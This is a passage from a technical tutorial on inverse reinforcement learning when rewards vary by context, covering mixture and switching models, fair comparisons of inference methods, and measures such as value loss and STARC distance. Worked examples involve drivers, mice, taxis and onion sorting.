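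The table is weaker evidence for the Dirichlet process itself. Choi and Kim attribute EM's results to local maxima, which a better starting point might avoid. Their method also differs from MLIRL in using a reward prior and optimal Q-values, not only in how it forms groups. On a separate 8×8 grid with very few demonstrations, neither method did better than fitting each demonstration separately, because there was too little data to group them correctly.

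Choi and Kim also recorded four people with different styles playing a Mario game three times each. The Dirichlet process sorted the games into five groups. It put one of the coin collector's games with the expert's, which they count as its only error, but it also split the enemy killer's three games into two groups. Both groups had a weight of 1.00 for killing enemies, with weights of −1.00 and −0.42 for collecting coins. EM, when set to four or eight groups, found only three, even after 100 restarts.

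Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020) developed a maximum-entropy counterpart in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*. It maximises the entropy of the trajectories within each group, subject to matching that group's features, and minimises the entropy of the groups' shares of the demonstrations. The second goal favours few groups, because two equal groups have an entropy of 0.69 and a single group has an entropy of zero. In their formula, a group's share multiplies its reward weights. A context with a tenth of the demonstrations therefore needs weights ten times as large as it would on its own, and the analyst has to undo this scaling before comparing contexts.

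They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that removes blemished onions from a conveyor belt. The demonstrator either picked up and inspected onions one at a time, or rolled several over to check them quickly. The new method had a lower value loss than the Dirichlet process and EM. The table shows how many of the 12 blemished onions each robot removed and, in brackets, how many good onions it wrongly removed.

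| Robot | Inspecting one at a time | Rolling |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 4 (0) | 8 (4) |
| Maximum entropy | 3 (0) | 6 (4) |
| Dirichlet process | 2 (0) | 5 (5) |
| EM with MLIRL | 3 (1) | 5 (4) |

The differences are one or two onions, so the value losses are the stronger evidence. In a few runs, the maximum-entropy method found one group instead of two. Its bias toward few groups makes this error more likely.

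### Noise that looks like context

A mixture can also find contexts that do not exist. Suppose an indifferent driver makes two trips of ten choices each and goes fast three times on one and seven times on the other. A gap of at least four occurs by chance in about 12% of such pairs of trips. EM with K = 2 would report two contexts, with the driver going fast 32% of the time in one and 68% in the other.

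The likelihood always favours the larger model, or at least never penalises it, so the analyst needs another criterion. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower is better:

BIC = (number of parameters) × ln n − 2 × log-likelihood

A one-context model has one parameter, the reward difference, while a two-context model has three, a reward difference for each context and the split between them. With n = 20 choices, the indifferent driver's BIC is 30.7 for one context and 36.0 for two, which correctly favours one. For the original driver, with one and eight fast choices, the BIC is 30.5 for one context and 28.3 for two, which favours two.

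BIC cannot establish that a context reflects a difference in preference, because a change in β can look the same. Evidence from outside the choices, such as the time of each trip, can help distinguish the two.

### Contexts that switch within an episode

If the context can change between steps, one label per demonstration is not enough. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (2015), give every step its own hidden reward and estimate the probability of switching from one reward to another in each state. EM still works, with three changes:

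1. The expectation step computes the probability of each reward at each step, using the choices before and after it.
2. The maximisation step fits each reward by MLIRL, weighting individual choices instead of whole trajectories.
3. It also estimates the switching probabilities, either separately for each visited state or from features such as the speed of traffic.

Afterwards, the Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence of rewards for a demonstration. If the probability of switching is zero, the method reduces to EM with MLIRL.

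Neighbouring choices can change which context seems more likely. Suppose a driver goes fast 10% of the time in a cautious context and 80% of the time in a hurried one. Given a single fast choice, the probability that the driver was in a hurry is 89%. Now suppose that choice comes in the middle of the sequence slow, slow, fast, slow, slow, and that the context stays the same from one choice to the next 90% of the time. The probability falls to 21%, because one unusual choice is more plausible than two changes of context.

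Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, criticise Dirichlet process mixtures for lacking this persistence. When these models assign contexts to individual steps, they often create redundant contexts and switch rapidly among them.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on two simulated grids, where it predicted the demonstrator's behavior almost as well as the true model did. In one grid, the demonstrator sometimes turned back at barriers. The method correctly estimated the probability of turning back at a barrier that did not appear in the data, because it had learned the effect of barriers in general.

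They then used 59 taxi trips in Singapore with the same origin and destination. One learned reward favoured driving straight to the destination and the other favoured a detour. Drivers on the detour tended to keep to it at low speed and to switch at high speed. A third reward came out similar to one of the others, so the researchers kept two. They started EM from 20 random points each time. The method fitted the trips better than EM without switching, but the score included the trips used for fitting, which favours the larger model.

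Zhu and colleagues use a simpler rule for switching, a Markov chain whose probabilities do not depend on the state. For the rewards, they use inverse Q-learning. It assumes the same demonstrator as Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL, with optimal Q-values, but fits the model by maximum likelihood. It recovers the rewards from the choice probabilities by solving linear equations, which avoids a search over rewards, and one version works without known transition probabilities. Like the 2015 method and Guo and colleagues' model of social norms, it assumes that the demonstrator plans as if the current reward will last. (Their paper says that the 2015 method works only in linearly solvable environments, a special class that is easier to plan in. But Nguyen and colleagues used ordinary MDPs and left that special class to future work.)

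On a simulated grid, Zhu and colleagues' method predicted held-out choices better than a causal entropy method whose rewards vary smoothly over time. It also correctly tracked when the demonstrator gave up on the goal. However, it also predicted better when both methods had only one reward, so some of its advantage comes from how it infers rewards rather than how it models switching.

They also analysed the mouse maze from the opening section. For the water-restricted mice, BIC selected two goals, which they named "thirsty" and "tired". Sheng and colleagues found three goals in the same animals. Mice with free access to water also had a "tired" goal, but "exploring" replaced "thirsty". This difference supports the labels, because the method had no information about which mice were short of water.

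In another experiment, nine mice chose between two water spouts, only one of which gave water at a time. BIC was similar for models with two and three contexts, and Zhu and colleagues chose three contexts because they were easier to interpret biologically. The third context is therefore useful for describing the mice's behavior, but it doesn't show how many goals a mouse has. The mice chose correctly 86% of the time in the context named "exploitation", 64% in "disengaged" and 56% in "exploration".

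### Grouping behaviour before inferring rewards

Some recent methods group demonstrations without using rewards. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) train a neural network to place similar trajectories close together, then group them with an algorithm that does not need K. They then infer a separate reward for each group using an adversarial method. This makes grouping errors visible before reward learning starts.

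They compared this with an adversarial method that learns the groups and rewards together and needs K and a few labelled examples. The table shows how well each method recovered the true groups in two simulated robot tasks, where 1 is perfect and 0 is about what chance would give.

| Task | True number | Joint method, K = 3 | K = 6 | K = 12 | Behaviour first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 6 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
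| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

Setting K too high hurt the results more here than in the puddle grid, so the advice to guess high does not apply to every method. The trajectories in these two tasks were easy to separate, and ordinary clustering of the raw data was also perfect with the right K. The neural network helped more in tasks with overlapping trajectories.

In a third task, a robot arm reached for one of six targets, and the behaviour-first method found 12 groups because it split the reaches for each target by whether the elbow bent up or down. Mone and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a user can choose the elbow's position. But the true reward depended only on the distance between fingertip and target, so the two groups for each target had the same goal. Combining their learned rewards reduced the distance to the true reward from 0.71 to 0.54 on a scale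 from 0 to 1.

This example shows the main weakness of grouping by behaviour. Drivers with the same preferences may take different roads because they live in different places, and some who take the same road may have different preferences. An analyst studying motives should test whether one reward can explain several groups before treating them as separate contexts.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) applies similar ideas to recorded decisions by students and clinicians, where experiments would be slow or unsafe. One method uses EM to group demonstrations by their hidden rewards, and predicted students' decisions better than methods with a single reward. Another divides each record into periods with different rewards, and did better than the alternatives on one educational and three clinical datasets. Islam also found that adding poor demonstrations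 without ranking their quality made the results worse.

### When the demonstrator knew more than the record shows

The methods so far look for a few contexts that recur. Benac and colleagues instead ask how much information would have to be missing for every decision to be nearly optimal. They keep one reward for all episodes and add the smallest adjustment to each episode that makes its actions fit:

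rₙ(x, a) = r(x, a) + Σ κₖ(x) zₙₖ(a)

x is the recorded state and r is the shared reward. Each κₖ is a bump around one point in the state space, and the adjustment zₙₖ(a) is how much episode n raises or lowers the reward for action a near that point. The method first fits r by causal entropy IRL with no adjustments. It then holds r fixed and fits the adjustments, with a penalty on their total size. This order stops the adjustments from explaining anything the recorded data can explain.

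In the blood-pressure example, suppose a quarter of patients receive treatment A, the rest receive B, and β is 1. The shared reward then favours B by ln 3 = 1.10. To give every recorded decision a probability of 95%, the analyst has to add 4.04 to the reward for A for each patient who received A, and 1.85 to the reward for B for each patient who received B. The average adjustment is 2.4 per patient. It measures missing information only if the doctors were experts, and the analyst cannot tell from the records whether they were.

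In simulated navigation, where the researchers knew what was missing, the size of the adjustments reflected how much was hidden. The average adjustment was 1.2 for one hidden left-or-right choice, 1.1 for two successive choices that depended on the same hidden fact, and 2.7 for two that depended on separate facts. The adjustments fell into two, two and four clusters respectively, matching the number of hidden contexts in each task.

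The method also worked well on records of treatment for low blood pressure in intensive care. Given only the time, it needed an average adjustment of 13.7. Adding variables that predicted treatment poorly barely changed this, to 13.6, while adding all the recorded variables reduced it to 5.6. With all the variables, the model matched 63% of treatments before the adjustments and 89% after them. Benac and colleagues note that earlier methods matched only 50 to 60%. But each adjustment uses the decisions in its own episode, so the 89% doesn't measure how well the model predicts new decisions.

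Even a correctly inferred reward may not be enough if the learner will have less information than the demonstrator. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two doors, one hiding gold worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. The task has six states: the start, two for hearing the tiger behind one door or the other, one for the gold, one for the tiger, and the end. The context is the tiger's position, which changes the transitions but not the reward.

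The demonstrator knows which door hides the tiger and always opens the other one. A learner who doesn't know where the tiger is sees the demonstrator open each door half the time. Copying that behaviour earns an average reward of −45. If listening gives a reward of −1 and always reveals where the tiger is, a learner who listens first earns 9, ignoring discounting. But no demonstration includes listening, because the demonstrator already knows where the tiger is.

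Vuorio and colleagues first infer the reward by Bayesian IRL, treating the context of each demonstration as unknown. This can show that gold is better than the tiger, but not how large the penalty for listening is, so the analyst supplies a prior for that penalty. The learner then plans with its uncertainty about the context included, which makes finding out the context worthwhile. This requires a simulator and a prior over contexts. Averaging the rewards of possible contexts, as in the 2011 mixture, omits this planning step and is best only if the learner cannot find out more about the context before acting.

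The prior for the cost of listening does not need to be precise when listening is reliable. A learner who has to open a door should listen first at any cost below 55, the difference between earning 10 after listening and an average of −45 without it. If the sound is sometimes misleading, the cost matters more, because the learner may need to listen several times. Opening a door has a positive expected reward only when the learner is more than 91% sure that the gold is behind it.

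## Running and judging a comparison

Most published comparisons of the three methods use tasks with a single reward. These tasks can test how well a method infers a reward from behaviour, but not how well it distinguishes a change in preference from a change in noise or luck. Many comparisons also vary the prior, the model of the demonstrator and the fitting algorithm at the same time, so any of these could explain a difference in results.

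### Grids, a racetrack and a sailing boat

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compared seven methods on a 16×16 grid divided into 16 square regions with randomly chosen rewards. Moves did not go as intended 30% of the time, and each demonstration followed an optimal policy for 60 steps. With 30 or more demonstrations, MLIRL's policies earned the most reward. Maximum-entropy IRL earned less, and the researchers suggest it is better suited to much longer demonstrations. They did not include Bayesian IRL.

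Short demonstrations are probably not the whole explanation, because maximum-entropy IRL lost little value in a similar test by Choi and Kim with only ten demonstrations of 50 steps. One difference is that Choi and Kim used the optimal policy for each inferred reward, while Babeş-Vroman's team used Boltzmann policies, which sometimes choose worse actions. With Boltzmann policies, the size of the reward weights affects the score. When β = 0.5, such a policy picks the better of two actions 73% of the time if their Q-values differ by 2, and 88% if they differ by 4. MLIRL fits its weights to this kind of policy, which may have given it an advantage.

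The test in Choi and Kim (2011) is closer to a controlled comparison. They used a 24×24 grid with 36 regions and drew each region's reward weight from a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 0.1. They fitted the maximum-entropy and action-level likelihoods, each with a uniform prior and with the same Gaussian as the prior. In the table, weight error is the straight-line distance between the inferred and true weight vectors.

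| Prior | Estimate | Weight error | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Maximum entropy | 6.05 | 0.33 |
| Uniform | Action-level, MAP | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| Uniform | Action-level, posterior mean | 3.27 | 1.38 |
| True Gaussian | Maximum entropy, MAP | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| True Gaussian | Action-level, MAP | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| True Gaussian | Action-level, posterior mean | 0.86 | 2.21 |

The prior matters most for weight error, but the choice of posterior summary matters more for value loss. The posterior mean loses over ten times as much value as the MAP estimate, although both use the same prior and likelihood.

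This is surprising, because the policy for the posterior mean has the smallest expected value loss when the prior and likelihood are correct. Here the likelihood was wrong because it allowed for mistakes, while the demonstrators were optimal. The sampler may also have stopped too early. With 144 weights on the same grid and the true prior, the value loss was only 0.54 for the posterior mean, against 0.45 for the MAP estimate. On a 32×32 grid with 64 weights and a uniform prior, it was 0.35 for the posterior mean and 1.63 for the MAP estimate. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean also had the lower weight error in all four problems for which Choi and Kim report both estimates, although they write that the MAP estimate was consistently better on both measures.

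With the true prior, the choice of likelihood made little difference in four of the six problems, where the value losses of the two MAP estimates differed by at most 0.03. The action-level likelihood did clearly better in the other two, which had 256 and 1,024 weights.

Choi and Kim's second test also compares the two summaries. A car must reach a goal on a racetrack, and its controls work 90% of the time at low speed but only 60% at high speed. Both estimates worked well when the demonstrator preferred low speed. The table shows the averages for a demonstrator who preferred high speed.

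| | Goal weight | High-speed weight | Steps to the goal | Steps at high speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 1.00 | 0.10 | 20.4 | 12.4 |
| MAP estimate | 1.00 | 0.29 | 24.8 | 16.0 |
| Posterior mean | 0.96 | 0.32 | 33.0 | 22.2 |

Both estimates make the reward for speed about three times too large. Their weights are nearly the same, but the policy for the posterior mean takes eight more steps to finish than the other policy. A small difference in weights can change which plan is best, so an analyst should compare the resulting behaviour as well as the weights.

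Ratia and colleagues compared maximum likelihood with two methods outside the three families. Policy matching minimises the squared difference between predicted and demonstrated action probabilities, and MWAL matches feature expectations. In one task, a boat has to reach a destination quickly in changing wind, and each move straight into the wind carries a penalty of 100,000. With 5,120 demonstrations, maximum likelihood scored −11.76, the same as the demonstrator. Policy matching scored −1,630 and MWAL −15,440, mostly because of a few moves into the wind. The experiment included neither maximum-entropy nor Bayesian IRL, so it provides no ranking of the three families.

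Ratia's team also warn against random rewards, which the two grid experiments above used. Tasks with random rewards often have so little structure that a method can do well just by finding the best location. The team instead designed grids with a narrow passage beside a pit and with paths that the agent must not leave, where a single wrong step loses a lot of reward.

### When the software makes the difference

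Snoswell and colleagues compared three algorithms for fitting the 2008 maximum-entropy model on FrozenLake, a 4×4 grid where the agent slips on ice and has to avoid holes. With 50 demonstrations, their exact algorithm had a value loss of 55.2, summed over states. The algorithms Ziebart's team published in 2008 and 2010 had losses of 634.0 and 596.7. A researcher using one of the older algorithms could easily have attributed the roughly tenfold higher loss to the maximum-entropy principle rather than the algorithm.

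The exact algorithm still had some value loss because even an optimal agent reaches the goal in only about 82% of episodes. With only the successful demonstrations, the loss fell to zero. Discarding failures makes the demonstrator look as lucky as the 2008 model assumes, so filtering the data this way biases a comparison towards that model.

The same team then predicted taxi routes in Porto. On held-out trips, both the 2008 algorithm and a model with random weights did far worse than assuming that every driver takes the shortest route. The algorithm's handling of random transitions cannot explain this, because transitions on a road network are deterministic. Without the random-weight and shortest-route baselines, the extent of the algorithm's failure would have been hard to see.

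In another example, from *Gridworld navigation* in the documentation for the econirl software package, 500 simulated agents chose their moves on an 8×8 grid according to the causal entropy model. Maximum likelihood, fitted by the nested fixed point algorithm, recovered their choice probabilities with an average error of 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Causal entropy IRL had an error of 0.3632 and did not converge in any of its three runs. Rawat and Rust explain that the two methods are equivalent for this kind of demonstrator, so the gap comes from the optimiser rather than the estimation principle.

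The package's developers attribute the failure to two features, a step penalty and the distance to the goal. They conclude that both cancel out of the choice probabilities because each has the same value for every action in a state. But only the immediate rewards cancel. A move also changes the agent's next distance from the goal, so the features still affect the Q-values through future rewards. The developers also say that the weights on these features may have ruined the policy in one of the runs, which could not have happened if they had cancelled.

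Checking for redundant features is still worthwhile, but the check has to include future feature values. For each pair of actions in the same state, the analyst computes the difference in every feature's expected discounted total under the fitted policy. If some combination of features has a difference of zero for every pair, the choices cannot determine the corresponding combination of weights.

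### Comparisons with several rewards

Only three published studies appear to run all three methods on tasks where the reward depends on context. Guo and colleagues recorded the context in their waiter and marathon tasks, but only the new method had a modular reward. The other two studies hid the context.

The maximum-entropy mixture did best on Arora and colleagues' onion-sorting task, but each method grouped the demonstrations differently, and the researchers think EM probably stopped at local optima. The ranking therefore reflects differences in grouping as well as in inference.

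In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) combined a maximum-entropy likelihood with a Dirichlet process and a neural-network reward. All the hidden contexts share part of the network, and each adds its own linear layer. They compared this method with EM and MLIRL, and with Choi and Kim's Bayesian mixture, on three grid tasks with three hidden rewards each. The new method had the lowest value loss, including when they moved the learned rewards to new random grids.

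Its advantage was largest in the two tasks with nonlinear rewards. In one of them, the reward for a cell depends on exactly how many neighbouring cells contain an object of a certain colour, which the older methods' linear rewards cannot represent. These results are therefore mainly evidence for the neural network. The demonstrations in these two tasks were only eight steps long, so a maximum-entropy likelihood can work with short demonstrations.

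Bighashdel and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They kept the likelihood and the network unchanged and fixed the number of contexts at two or five. Value loss rose when this number was wrong. None of the three studies varied only the inference method.

### Designing a fair comparison

Because the name of each method stands for a bundle of choices, a fair comparison varies each choice separately:

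| Choice | Settings |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Action-level with optimal Q-values, MLIRL, causal entropy, 2008 maximum entropy |
| Prior | Uniform, informative |
| Summary | MAP estimate, posterior mean |
| Treatment of context | Pooled, separate, linked |

Crossing these settings gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 fits per dataset. If that is too many, the analyst can start with one likelihood and vary the other settings, then try the other likelihoods on the most interesting combinations.

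One program can implement all three treatments of context. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the rewards for most tasks are close to their average, and penalise departures from it. No penalty gives separate fits, a very large penalty gives a pooled fit, and anything in between links the contexts.

The comparison itself then has six steps:

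1. Give every method the same demonstrations, features, transition probabilities and discount factor.
2. Use the same planning accuracy, and run every optimiser and sampler until it converges. Report any runs that fail.
3. Match β and the scale of the prior together.
4. Generate demonstrations from each of the four likelihoods in turn, and from a demonstrator that none of them describes, such as a short-sighted one.
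5. Include a control in which the context changes but the reward does not.
6. Turn every inferred reward into a policy in the same way, and include simple baselines. Repeat all of this on many datasets and compare the methods on each one.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Suppose two analysts use the same standard normal prior for the driver who went fast once in ten choices, but one sets β to 1 and the other to 0.5. The first model predicts 22% fast choices and the second 35%. The prior makes large rewards unlikely, and a smaller β turns the same reward into a weaker preference. The second analyst would have to double the prior's standard deviation to make the models equivalent.

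A uniform prior also needs the same bounds in every fit. For a driver who drove slowly ten times out of ten, a uniform prior from −10 to 10 gives a MAP estimate of −10 and a posterior mean of about −6.3. The bounds largely determine both estimates and the gap between them.

In step 4, each method should do best on demonstrations from its own model. Its results on demonstrations from other models are more useful, since real demonstrators follow none of the models exactly. The analyst should adjust β for each simulated demonstrator so that they all choose the best action about equally often. Otherwise, a method may appear robust only because the other methods were given noisier data.

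The control in step 5 measures how often a method finds a context effect that does not exist. The contexts should differ in the number of routes or the amount of luck, as in the three-route and icy-road examples, and also in noise and the amount of data. The amount of data matters because a prior shrinks estimates from small samples more, which an analyst could mistake for a change in preference.

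With real demonstrations, the analyst can create a control by shuffling the context labels between episodes and refitting. For example, twelve trips, six in each context, can be split into two groups of six in 462 ways. If the labels were irrelevant, the real split would improve the log-likelihood more than any other only once in 462 times. Shuffling works only when the contexts have the same transitions, because otherwise a trip could receive a label under which its route did not exist.

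### Measuring the error

Raw weight error is the easiest measure to compute and often the most misleading. In Choi and Kim's 36-weight problem, guessing zero for every weight would give an error of about 1.9, lower than any of the three estimates with a uniform prior. Maximum margin planning, which they also tested, had a weight error of 0.85 but a value loss of 10.74, while maximum entropy had a weight error of 6.05 and a value loss of 0.33.

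Weight error penalises harmless changes in scale. Doubling every reward doesn't change any optimal policy, but it gives the same weight error as replacing every reward with zero. A demonstrator who never errs makes the problem worse, because larger weights keep improving the fit.

Value loss avoids the problem because it depends only on which policy is optimal for the inferred reward. If several policies are optimal, the analyst should report their average or worst value loss. Otherwise, a reward of zero everywhere could score well just because the tie happened to be broken in favor of a good policy.

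An average over contexts can hide a serious failure. Suppose the driver's true reward difference, fast minus slow, is −2.20 in school hours and 1.39 at night. A policy based on the pooled estimate of −0.20 always goes slow, which loses nothing in school hours and 1.39 per choice at night. If 90% of the test choices are in school hours, the average loss is only 0.14. The analyst should therefore report the loss in each context and identify the worst one.

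Value loss can also miss errors that matter for a different purpose. An analyst who wants to explain the driver's motives, or to use the reward in a new task, needs to compare the rewards themselves. EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) and STARC (standardised reward comparison) do this after removing differences that cannot affect the optimal policy. One version of STARC first replaces each reward with

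R(s, a) − V(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where V is the value of a fixed policy, such as choosing at random. Adding a state-dependent potential to the reward does not change this quantity. The next step scales the results for the two rewards to the same length, so multiplying a reward by a positive number has no effect either. The distance is then

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is 1 if the two results point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The distance runs from 0 to 1.

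EPIC uses a similar formula, where ρ is a correlation. It removes the potential by averaging rewards over states and actions that the analyst chooses, without using the transition probabilities. The result can therefore depend on rewards for transitions that never happen. STARC uses the task's own transitions, so the analyst must recompute it if a context changes those transitions.

The table applies these measures to four estimates of the driver's reward, with equal weight on the two contexts.

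| Estimate | School hours | Night | Weight error | Worst value loss | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both doubled | −4.40 | 2.78 | 2.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Night doubled | −2.20 | 2.78 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Wrong at night | −2.20 | −0.10 | 1.49 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| Pooled | −0.20 | −0.20 | 2.55 | 1.39 | 0.62 |

Only the first estimate is correct apart from its scale, but weight error ranks it last. The second estimate recommends the right action in both contexts but exaggerates the preference for speed at night. A distance computed separately for each context would be zero and miss this error. To compare the strength of preferences across contexts, an analyst should therefore compute one distance over all contexts together.

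Another option is to fix the arbitrary part of the reward before comparing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) studies rules for doing this, such as setting the reward for one "anchor" action to a known value in every state. The resulting rewards have a clear meaning only if the rule is true of the demonstrator. If waiting is the anchor action and the driver dislikes waiting more in the morning, the error will appear as a context effect in the rewards for other actions.

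When the true reward is unknown, analysts usually rely on held-out likelihood, the probability that the fitted model assigns to choices left out of the fit. This can distinguish between estimates that imply the same best action. Suppose the driver went slow in all ten recorded choices and then goes fast once in the next ten. An estimate of −6.9 from a long run of gradient ascent gives these new choices a log-likelihood of −6.9. The MAP estimate of −1.63 gives them −3.4, because it assigns a higher probability to a fast choice.

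Every model should predict each action from what the demonstrator knew at the time, so that the scores are comparable. The 2008 model also assigns probabilities to the outcomes of random events, and the analyst should leave these probabilities out of the score. If the context is hidden, the analyst can infer it from the first part of each held-out episode and score the predictions for the rest. Using the same choices to infer the context and to test the predictions makes the model look better than it is.

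A perfect held-out likelihood does not prove that the reward is right, since a model can predict familiar behaviour by treating expected future rewards as immediate ones. A stronger test leaves out whole contexts, as Belogolovsky and colleagues did, or changes the transitions. The analyst should separate new contexts that lie between the recorded ones from those outside their range, because predictions for the latter depend much more on the assumed form of the reward.

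Some studies instead report how often the learned policy chooses the demonstrator's action, but this measure can hide large differences in performance. In Ratia and colleagues' sailing task, one version of maximum likelihood and one version of policy matching both agreed with the demonstrator in 93.91% of states, but the first earned −11.76 and the second −416. The measure counts all disagreements equally, whether the policy chose another good route or made a disastrous move into the wind.

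With Bayesian methods, one can also score a policy under many rewards sampled from the posterior. Brown and colleagues did this with 2,000 rewards after a single ambiguous demonstration, and their cautious policies beat the maximum-entropy policy in both average and worst-case return. This comparison is reasonable if one accepts the posterior, but it is not a neutral test of the inference methods, because the cautious policies optimise a combination of average and worst-case return under that same posterior. The maximum-entropy policy did not use the posterior and was random by design.

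A fairer test of a posterior is to draw true rewards from the prior, simulate demonstrations from the likelihood and check how often the 90% intervals contain the true rewards. Over many simulations, they should do so 90% of the time. If they do not, the sampler or the approximation is faulty. Repeating the test with a different kind of demonstrator shows how overconfident the posterior becomes when the likelihood is wrong.

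### Diagnosing a suspicious result

Some errors produce recognisable patterns. In an example from Vuorio and colleagues, a hidden context determines where each action leads. An analyst who averages the transitions over the contexts values two states in proportion to how often the demonstrator visits them. If the demonstrator reaches the better state on fewer than half of the trips, the analyst ranks it below the other. Inferring the context of each trip can correct the order.

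Patterns in the errors can also show that a context is missing. In the navigation tasks of Benac and colleagues, the adjustments formed one group for each hidden context. Random mistakes would be less likely to form such consistent groups.

If repeated runs give different rewards with different likelihoods, some runs have stopped at local peaks or before converging. If the likelihoods are equal, the data probably cannot distinguish the rewards, and more computing time will not help.

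The table lists these and other common symptoms. Each can have more than one cause, so the last column suggests a check.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A context weight stays at its starting value, or its posterior equals its prior | The context does not interact with anything the demonstrator controls | Multiply the context by features of the actions |
| The pooled reward is near zero and predicts badly in every context | Opposite preferences cancel out | Fit the contexts separately and compare held-out likelihood |
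| The estimate for one context keeps growing with more iterations | The demonstrator never erred in that context | Add a prior and vary its width |
| All preferences in a context shrink by the same factor | More noise, or weaker preferences | Find a choice whose reward is known to be the same in both contexts |
| Contexts with less data have weaker preferences | The prior pulls small samples towards its centre | Use equally large samples, or vary the prior |
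| A preference changes when a route opens or closes | The wrong backup | Refit with a different backup |
| An apparent dislike of risk grows with the stakes | The 2008 model's treatment of luck | Refit with the causal entropy model |
| Weight error is large but value loss is small | A harmless change in scale or potential | Compute a STARC distance |
| Most actions match but value loss is large | A few costly mistakes | Examine the states where the most value is lost |
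| The MAP estimate does well but the posterior mean does badly | A sampler that has not converged, or a β that is too low | Run several long chains, then vary β |
| Two programs for the same model disagree | A faulty approximation or optimiser | Test both on a task small enough to list every trajectory |
| Predictions are good until the transitions change | The reward includes expected future value | Fit demonstrations from two sets of transitions together |
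| Several hidden contexts have nearly the same policy | Too many contexts in the model | Merge them and compare held-out likelihood |
| Errors fall into consistent groups of episodes | A context missing from the data | Look for a recorded variable that separates the groups |
| The ranking of states follows how often the demonstrator visits them | Transitions averaged over a hidden context | Infer the context of each episode |
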